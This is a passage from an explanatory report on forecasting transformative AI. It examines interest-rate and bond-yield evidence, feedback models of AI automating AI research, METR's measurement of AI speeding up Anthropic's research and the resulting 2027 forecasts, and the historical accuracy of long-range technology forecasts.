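| 0% | $55, 2.0% | $55, 2.0% |
| 10% | $50, 2.3% | $50, 2.4% |
| 50% | $30, 4.1% | $28, 4.4% |
| 90% | $10, 8.0% | $6, 10.1% |

The two outcomes have almost the same effect on the interest rate at low and moderate probabilities, so the rate can't show which of them investors have in mind. A 10% chance of either adds less than half a percentage point to the rate, which other causes could easily hide. A low rate is therefore evidence that investors don't consider an acceleration likely within 30 years, but hardly any evidence that they rule it out.

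In the essay before their paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in that period or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) takes the first view and adds a test based on other assets. As AGI approaches, companies it could replace should lose value, while those that supply what it needs should gain.

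The second conclusion is hard to dismiss. Bond prices contain information about AI only if enough traders have thought about it, and in early 2023 few pension fund managers had probably considered explosive growth. A trader who did expect it could bet that rates would rise, but the bet would pay only once other traders agreed, and the profit would be useless if AI caused human extinction. If agreement took 15 years, most funds would have closed the position long before.

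People may also not behave as the model assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on saving depends on the kind of economic growth. If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar matters less in the future. But if AI makes it possible to buy something entirely new, such as 20 more years of healthy life, people might save more to afford it. And someone who fears extinction may still save in case everyone survives.

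Interest rates also depend on inflation, central banks, government borrowing and the age of the population. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, found only a modest or even negative relationship between real rates and growth. Chow and colleagues compared medium-term rates across countries and found that they were higher where people expected more growth and where growth turned out to be higher. This finding supports the theory for ordinary differences in growth, but the theory has not been tested in any country with growth of 30%.

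### Bond yields around AI releases

Looking at how rates change when news about AI arrives can reduce the problem of other causes. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measured yields on US government bonds, which are the annual returns to investors who buy at the current price. The first version used model releases from 2023 and 2024. A July 2026 update covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

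Bond yields fell around the model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if markets were coming to expect explosive growth or extinction. The decline began before the releases, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some of the models. To test whether the pattern was due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the changes with those around randomly chosen dates in the same year. The direction of the result held when they left out up to three releases and when they allowed for other economic news.

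The study classified a release as good news about AI progress if the median Metaculus date for AGI moved earlier around that time, and as bad news if it moved later. Yields fell mainly around the good-news releases. They changed less around the bad-news releases and did not rise, possibly because even those releases made people more optimistic about other AI abilities.

In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Thirty permanent reductions in growth of that size would add up to about 1.5 points, which is most of an ordinary economy's growth. It seems unlikely that investors became so pessimistic during an investment boom, and Andrews and Farboodi call the magnitudes large and the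 model restrictive.

Yields could also fall while expected growth rises for several other reasons. AI profits may go mainly to wealthy households, which save much of their income and buy safe bonds. The people whose trades set bond prices may expect to lose out even if the economy as a whole gains. Greater uncertainty could also make people save more, though Andrews and Farboodi find little sign of this. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt look safer, so investors accept a lower return on it.

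Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developers can run, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. Investors may therefore care about who will profit from AI as well as how capable it is, so the speed of AI progress alone may not explain the changes in yields.

Share prices are even harder to convert into a date, because a company's shares can rise on hopes of higher profits without any change in expected economy-wide growth. Anthropic's shares rose 17% above their offer price when trading began on 19 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). That month, AI Futures Project moved its date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. But investors who expect Anthropic to take business from its rivals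 would pay more for the shares even if they thought world growth would stay at 3%.

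## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

In November 2026, some forecasters moved their dates to 2027, largely because of measurements from inside one company, Anthropic. They interpret those measurements with a modern version of Good's loop.

### The feedback equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, set out the equation behind many of these forecasts. A is the quality of AI software, roughly how much work a developer gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and E is research effort. Software then improves at the rate

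dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find and λ measures how much extra researchers speed things up. Once AI does all the research, effort depends on the software itself. Software that runs twice as efficiently supports twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. E is then proportional to A, which gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

with c constant. This is Ord's equation with p equal to 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to research. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is above 1, the growing workforce outweighs the growing difficulty and progress speeds up. If r is exactly 1, software improves at a constant percentage rate, and below 1 it slows down.

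Automated researchers could greatly outnumber human ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day. At that rate, OpenAI's models could do the work of 20 million researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands of people. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than current ones.

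### From r to 17 months

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the results and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes r about 1.39.

Li and colleagues use these values as an example. They start from software that doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the actual pace, which is a growth rate of 0.154 a month. The time to infinity is 1/((p − 1)g), as it was for the hyperbolic economy:

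1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months

Chan and colleagues also arrive at 17 months, but for a different event, the point at which AI progress is ten times as fast as today. They assume that the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months and that each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. In months, the doublings take

4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5

which adds up to about 17. At that point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the doublings continued in this way, software quality would reach infinity after 19 months. Li and colleagues' figure is shorter because they let growth speed up during the first doubling, which then takes 3.9 months.

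Both calculations start from the date when AI does all the research, which it does not yet do. Chan and colleagues write that, under some tentative extrapolations, AI would complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, and that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. If full automation came in July 2028, the formula would reach infinity around the end of 2029.

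The waiting time is very sensitive to r. The next table keeps β at 1.01 and the starting growth rate at 0.154 a month.

| Returns to research (r) | Months from full automation to infinity |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | Never: each doubling takes about 21% longer than the last |
| 1 | Never: quality doubles every 4.5 months |
| 1.1 | 64 |
| 1.2 | 32 |
| 1.39 | 17 |
| 1.9 | 7 |

The evidence doesn't settle which row is right. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for r in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress doesn't explode. As an illustration, Li and colleagues turn the first interval into a probability distribution, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to reach infinity is 17 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years. Including the cases that never reach infinity,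 the median is about 27 months.

The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord describes λ as the effect of researchers duplicating one another's work, which should keep it at 1 or below. The estimate may be too high because computing power grew quickly over the same years as the number of researchers, so some gains from bigger computers were attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r too high as well. If r is 1.39 but λ is 1, β has to be 0.72, and the wait rises from 17 months to 23.

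Other errors would make estimates of r too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. The existing estimates also measure A by how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently the model runs, and nobody knows how similar the two are.

### What random timing does

The equation treats progress as smooth, though real discoveries come at irregular intervals. In Li and colleagues' version, improvements arrive at random, more often as the software gets better, and each one raises quality by a fixed percentage. Whether the explosion happens still depends only on whether r is above 1, but chance shifts the date by an amount that depends on the size of a typical improvement.

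| Size of each improvement | Average months to infinity | 90% range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | Practically none |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Early and late arrivals cancel out when progress comes from hundreds of small improvements, but when it comes from a few large ones, its timing depends heavily on the first, because the waits are longest at the start. If chance delays a company's first breakthrough by a year, everything after it also comes a year late.

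Li and colleagues also calculate how soon an observer could tell the explosion from steady growth, assuming the observer knows the normal rate of discovery and sees every improvement as it happens. If each improvement adds 1%, the observer needs to see 130 of them to be wrong no more than 5% of the time. That takes 6.6 months and leaves ten months on average before progress becomes infinite in the model. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs to see nine, which takes 17 months and leaves less than two months. By then progress is already more than ten times as fast as it was. Outsiders watching real companies see only benchmark scores and occasional releases, so they would probably find out later.

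### Why a delay prevents infinity

An improvement adds to the research workforce only after the developer has trained and deployed a system that uses it. Training runs for the leading models can take three months or more. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay D to the equation, so that today's research effort depends on the software of D months ago. With any delay, even a very short one, software quality never reaches infinity.

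To see why, divide time into stretches of length D. The researchers working during any stretch run on software that existed by its start. Their number is finite, so they make finite progress. The next stretch therefore also starts from a finite level, and so does every later one. Ord's argument about generation time leads to the same result.

With a delay, growth no longer reaches infinity at a finite date, but an intelligence explosion is still possible. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the number of times quality has doubled itself eventually doubles every 6.4 months, which is faster than any exponential growth. If quality had doubled ten times by some date, it would have doubled 20 times about half a year later and 40 times about half a year after that.

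Developers can shorten the delay by improving the same model repeatedly instead of training a new one. Ord discusses a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so speed would become infinite after four years. In practice, chips are made in factories, which take years to build even if the chips are designed much faster.

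Software also has physical limits, which must eventually push r below 1. The size of the acceleration depends on how far away those limits are. If software quality could rise only a hundredfold before the gains ran out, progress under the equation would peak at about six times today's pace, rather than ten or a thousand times.

### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

The equation describes a future in which AI does all the research, while METR tried to measure how much AI already speeds up research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where it could interview staff and had access to data on training, computing and unreleased models. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

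METR's main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the finding that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's comparable figure for all developers together is 1.4. METR's overall estimate of a doubling, which applies to well-specified tasks, has a wider range of 1.3 to 3 because the statistical interval covers only some of the possible errors.

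METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research work. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. People still run the research and use the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would matter more soon.

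Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and Infobae reports that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR said the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's staff disagreed on some points. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, which makes its judgement more credible than a company's statement about itself, but it depends on companies for access.

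METR noted that the figure could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look fast by comparison. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

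### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic had published several numbers before METR's assessment, some of them much more dramatic. They differ mainly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day by contributors, spring 2026 | 8 times | 2021–2024 |
| Research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, August 2026 | 26% | 1% in March 2026 |
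| Staff's own estimates of their productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | Working without AI |
| Rise in capability index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times | The earlier rate |

Code is the easiest research output to count but perhaps the hardest to interpret, since AI may write longer code than people do, or code that nobody needed. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. On that assumption, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree with him.

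The staff estimates come from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, and METR considered them very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the case about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the staff survey behind that case provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. In METR's own survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported that AI tools had tripled their speed but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times.

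Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim that Anthropic's Mythos model made the company's employees four times as productive. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would do equally well with no AI if its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay calls this very unlikely and adds that believing it would be a reason for much earlier forecasts.

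AI can also speed up individuals a lot while speeding up the company much less. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which the team spends 45 waiting for experiments to run on scarce computers. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at everything else, the other 55 days shrink to fewer than five. The project then takes about 50 days, half as long as before. Even infinitely fast staff would need 45 days. If Anthropic is in this position, most of the possible speed-up has already happened, unless AI also finds ways to do without the experiments.

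The company's published estimates of its overall pace, listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agree much better with METR's. In September the documentation for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the documentation for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Without those models, Mowshowitz writes, someone could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying trend had not changed.

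### The move to 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. Lifland and colleagues each thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected one soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In the new forecasts, the group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

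They read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They then made new forecasts in six ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
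| Extend staff's self-reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rising share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run AI Futures Project's own model many times and keep the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

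The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Several rely on self-reports by Anthropic or its staff, and METR's assessment influenced the overall forecast more than anything else. Three of the trend extrapolations also ignore any further acceleration from automation, so their dates would be too late if AI is speeding up AI research.

The February date comes from keeping only the model runs in which AI was already speeding up research 1.7 times by November. Those are the fastest few per cent, so most of the model's runs had been too slow. This filtering is correct if the model was right and the world followed one of its unlikely paths, but if the model was wrong, the remaining runs may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion. Also requiring that AI sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May gives later dates.

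A surprising result should also raise some doubt about the measurement. Suppose the chance of such a speed-up was 4%, and METR's method would report one 10% of the time when none had happened. Out of 1,000 cases, the method would report 40 real speed-ups and 96 false ones, so a report would be right only about 29% of the time. This calculation shows how much the move to 2027 depends on a figure that few people can check. It is not an estimate of METR's reliability, because the forecasters had other evidence and a 4% prior from a failed model deserves limited weight.

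All of these dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but one is a real possibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Li and colleagues' equations suggest that if a company permanently moved half of its automated researchers to other work, such as safety, the wait for infinity would rise from 17 months to about 44. To turn the explosion into ordinary exponential growth, the company would have to keep raising the share of researchers it moved, to 47% once software was ten times as good as today and 85% once it was a thousand times as good.

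### Replies and doubts

Anthropic largely accepted METR's findings. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that many of the conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. His agreement adds little independent support, because METR's data came from his company, which was about to sell shares to the public.

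Some readers thought METR had been slow to notice. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the doubling, but he reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

The best reason for caution may be the gap between Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up and the 1.4-fold speed-up across all developers. The gap could mean that Anthropic is ahead and the others will follow. It could also mean that Anthropic had a good year, or that it tuned its models more closely to the benchmarks, which can happen unintentionally. Chan and colleagues explain that recent progress in mathematics and coding has come largely from models that generate attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Such training works best on tasks whose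 answers are easy to check, and the index consists of such tasks. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with daily work inside OpenAI and Google points to the same problem.

The combined revenue of several companies can also grow faster each year when no single company's growth is speeding up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But throughout that period OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and triples every year while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their total rises from $11 billion to $40 billion, then $190 billion, then $1,270 billion. Its annual growth goes from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold to 6.7-fold because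 the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Revenue would be evidence of acceleration only if Anthropic kept growing tenfold after it had become most of the total.

The need for computing to run experiments is the most serious obstacle to a full explosion. Chan and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, which found that software alone cannot produce an explosion if testing a new idea takes computing in proportion to the size of the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't help in that case, because they reduce the computing needed for experiments and for training runs by the same factor. If researchers can instead learn what they need from small experiments, the obstacle largely disappears. Researchers already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, but nobody has shown that this works for every important idea.

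The economist Tom Cunningham and his co-authors ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour or training compute. Chan and colleagues report that, in this 2026 analysis, the productivity gains had not reached that point, though newer systems were probably getting close. METR's doubling is consistent with this, because AI can make research twice as fast while people remain essential. If the gains then stopped, research would stay at the new pace. One year of data can't show whether the gains will stop.

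### From AI research to other technology

An explosion in AI research would not immediately speed up technology in general. AI research is unusually easy to automate because nearly all of it happens on computers and its results are quick to measure. An AI system can change some code and test within hours whether the change helped, whereas testing a new drug means waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover. Chan and colleagues, who think such an explosion is possible, accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, new materials need new supply chains, and regulators have to approve the results.

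AI could also become superhuman in programming and mathematics long before it can do other things well, partly because training data are easier to get in those fields. A model can practise mathematics against a proof checker millions of times, but in biology it depends on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

The counterargument is that a sufficiently capable AI would need fewer experiments because it could choose them better and learn more from each result. It could also design robots to run laboratories and factories around the clock. Chan and colleagues think an explosion could bring medical cures and new kinds of manufacturing forward by years or decades. How much of this is possible depends on how capable AI becomes before software reaches its limits, and no measurement inside an AI company can yet show this.

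The delay could easily push a general acceleration into the 2030s or later, even if AI Futures Project is right about 2027. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027, its developer immediately hands all research over to it, and AI progress is ten times as fast 17 months later, in mid-2029. If laboratories, factories and regulators need three to 15 years to catch up, technological progress as a whole becomes ten times as fast sometime between 2032 and 2044. World output could take even longer to accelerate because of the economy-wide bottlenecks that growth economists describe.

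The researchers AI Impacts surveyed thought a dramatic speed-up was unlikely even within two years after high-level machine intelligence. A superhuman AI researcher is an earlier milestone than high-level machine intelligence, because it does not have to be able to run a laboratory or build a factory.

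## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Researchers have checked several hundred published technology forecasts whose predicted dates have passed. Between a sixth and a half came true at about the predicted time, depending on the method. Forecasts that extended a measured trend usually did better than those in which experts named a year for an invention, though the two kinds of forecast rarely covered the same things.

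### The 1964 Delphi study

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked 82 people what would happen over the next 50 years in science, population, automation, space, war and weapons. About half were staff or consultants of the RAND Corporation, the Californian research institute that ran the study.

RAND researchers had developed the method, called Delphi, to keep forceful speakers and fear of losing face from swaying a group of experts. Participants fill in a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and of the reasons for unusual ones, and then answer again. Gordon and Helmer ran four rounds about two months apart. For each invention, participants spread their probability over several periods, and the organisers worked out the year by which each person gave it a 50% chance of arriving. The forecast date is the median of those years.

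The answers tended to converge, but the date they converged on could change considerably. The table gives two examples, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| Development | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control over some hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widespread use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

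The forecast date for the drugs moved 67 years in about four months. Gordon and Helmer had clarified the wording between rounds, and some participants had changed, so they couldn't tell how much of the shift came from better arguments. A narrow range of answers in the last round therefore did not guarantee that the date was reliable, and Gordon and Helmer did not claim that it did.

In *The Delphi Method*, Gordon (2016) counts desalination, oral contraceptives, organ transplants and central data banks among the panel's successes, and fusion power, limited weather control and a crewed landing on Mars among its failures. He calls this review cursory, gives no overall count and does not assess timing. For example, he lists automated translation as a success. The panel expected it no later than reliable weather forecasts, for which its median date was 1975, but translation software good enough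 for everyday use took decades longer.

The population panel forecast slower growth than the past trend implied because it expected birth control to spread. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, notes that the panel predicted a world population of 8 billion in 2100, but the world had almost reached that level by 2020. Von Foerster's curve, published four years before the RAND study, eventually overestimated population by far more than the panel underestimated it.

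Open Philanthropy commissioned a stricter count, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Mullins's team could check 61 of the 1964 forecasts and found that only about one in six had come true on time.

Other researchers had doubted the method much earlier. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a review which RAND itself published, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and had not been scientifically validated. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) followed up with participants in a separate Delphi study from 1969 and found that the forecasts had been too optimistic and that many participants were thoroughly disillusioned with the project. These findings suggest caution about newer panels whose members revise their answers after reading one another's arguments, since agreement reached this way may owe little to evidence. They do not show that experts would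 have done better without Delphi.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight people with scientific and industrial experience rate each one on a five-point scale, from "What were they thinking?" at the bottom to a remarkable prediction that had come true at the top. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating fell within the top two grades.

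*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 of the 100 forecasts were judged correct. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and a cheap defence against ballistic missiles. The judges disagreed widely about how many of the innovations had happened, mostly because some descriptions were vague, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

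Whether 45% is a good result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, but also that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser infers their confidence from a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, for which they would have accepted bets at odds somewhere between 5 to 1 against and 5 to 1 in favor. The upper end of that range is a probability of 83%, so if they considered the first 100 more likely than these, they gave each at least an 83% chance, and at least 83 should have come true. On this reading, Kahn and Wiener were far too confident, and halving all their probabilities would have made them about right.

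Accuracy also varied greatly between fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, far above the overall figure. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though its data could not explain why. One plausible reason is that computing kept getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate, so many uses that were technically possible but too expensive in 1967 became affordable by 2000, whereas hibernation needed a discovery that nobody made.

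### 435 forecasts under one rule

Mullins's team took forecasts made at least ten years ahead from 16 documents, including the RAND study, *The Year 2000*, *The Limits to Growth* and several United Nations reports. Of these forecasts, 761 were clear enough to assess, and the team could establish what had happened for 435.

A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast for 2000 would be a success if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By the same rule, Roodman's 2020 forecast for 2047 would be a success if the event happened between about 2039 and 2055.

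The next table uses the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, which leaves out 12 that missed by more than 23 years. The table also omits two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts | Happened on time | Happened within 23 years of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Judging a trend without a formula | 36 | 42% | 69% |
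| Computer and economic models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | 33% |

Forecasts based on numerical trends were right almost three times as often as expert forecasts, a difference too large to be chance. But the two groups covered very different subjects. Half of the trend forecasts that the team checked came from one United Nations report on urban and rural population, which changes slowly. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 Delphi, whose participants had to consider gravity control and bases on Mars. A trend forecaster would have had no data on either. The table is therefore good evidence that some questions are easier than others, but much weaker evidence that trend forecasts beat experts on the same question.

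Fye and colleagues, including Mullins, had earlier studied about 300 short- and long-range technology forecasts. They found that quantitative methods were best at predicting *when* something would happen, while experts were best at predicting *whether* it would. In Mullins's longer-range sample, experts came last on both. Experts may know which products are already on the way, which would give them much less of an advantage over 20 or 30 years. This explanation is only a guess, because almost all of the expert forecasts came from one study.

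Mullins concludes that every method did better than uninformed guessing, but the data do not support this for experts. Mullins calculates that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, so 58 guesses would produce about 12 successes. The experts had ten. The statistical test could not rule out that experts were at least as good as guessers, and Mullins treated this as evidence that they were better, but a test that fails to find a difference can't establish one. However, the 21% figure assumes that every event happens within a 59-year period. Guesses about events that may never happen would succeed less often, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts.

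Mullins found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for ten-year forecasts. The longer-range forecasts could be less precise and still succeed, because the 30% rule allows an error of nine years on a 30-year forecast but only three years on a ten-year one. Fye and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy fell as the horizon grew.

Mullins also found that the events that had happened were as likely to have come early as late. Nobody can say how late the others will be. Among the expert forecasts that came true, the event arrived on average about six years earlier than predicted. But two-thirds of the expert forecasts had not come true within 23 years of their dates, so looking only at the successes would make experts seem too cautious.

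The success rate was 37% for technology forecasts, 41% for population forecasts and 18% for economic forecasts. The low economic rate matters for forecasts of explosive growth, which concern output as well as technology. Mullins cautions that more than half of the economic forecasts came from games and scenarios, which may partly explain the difference.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 review by Muehlhauser, advises against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's study. One reason is that the team treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a given year. This works for inventions but gives strange results for quantities. For example, a 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, and the concentration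 passed 380 in about 2005. The forecast was about 10 parts per million too high, but it would count as a success under the timing rule because the five-year error is well within 30% of the 28-year forecast period.

Vague wording is a more common problem. In 1964 the RAND panel expected a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Thousands of people had access to computer networks by 1991, but billions did not until much later, so whether the forecast was right depends on what "wide" means. The panel also expected "general immunization" against bacteria and viruses by 2000. Gordon counts this as a failure, presumably because no single treatment protects against everything. Mullins's researchers pointed out that vaccines against individual diseases had existed since the early 1900s, so if those count, the forecast was already true in 1964.

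Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so nobody can tell how good a forecaster's success rate is. Getting half of one's predictions right is excellent for someone who gave each a 50% chance, but poor for someone who gave each 90%. There is also usually no baseline to show how hard the predictions were. The review's example of an easy one is that world population will be above 5 billion in ten years, and a forecaster could make a hundred predictions like that and get them all right. Researchers could correct for this if someone had polled ordinary educated people at the time or extended the existing trend in a straight line, but hardly anyone did.

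Forecasters also had little reason to try hard. The review found no sign that the organisers of even the most famous exercises ever checked their own results. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), an article about professional futurists, adds that many of their forecasts belong to clients and stay secret, and that nobody gains much by re-examining old ones. The forecasts people remember are therefore a biased sample. Writers remember the ones that support their view of long-range forecasting, whether correct predictions of satellites or failed predictions of flying cars.

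The 435 forecasts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Many are for the same year, 2000, so one surprise, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, could make dozens of them wrong. None of the 423 in the statistical analysis extended more than 36 years ahead, while a forecast made in 2026 for 2070 extends 44 years.

### What political forecasts add

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by designing the questions before anyone answered them. In his long-running study of political experts, every question had a fixed set of possible answers. For example, experts predicted whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. Someone who picked at random from those three answers would be right a third of the time, so Tetlock could measure how much the experts improved on chance. The questions covered periods of one to 25 years.

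When Philip Tetlock published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. He later wrote that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance five years out, and that nobody had shown an ability to predict politics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy, found this summary somewhat too gloomy. Accuracy fell between the short-term questions and those that mostly covered three to five years, but by less than he had expected from the usual descriptions of the result.

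Tetlock's later tournaments, which produced the first superforecasters, mostly used questions that closed within six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance at saying which outcome was more likely. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. If their skill kept declining that slowly, they might still do better than chance ten years ahead. But a one-year record isn't enough to tell, and the decline could easily become steeper.

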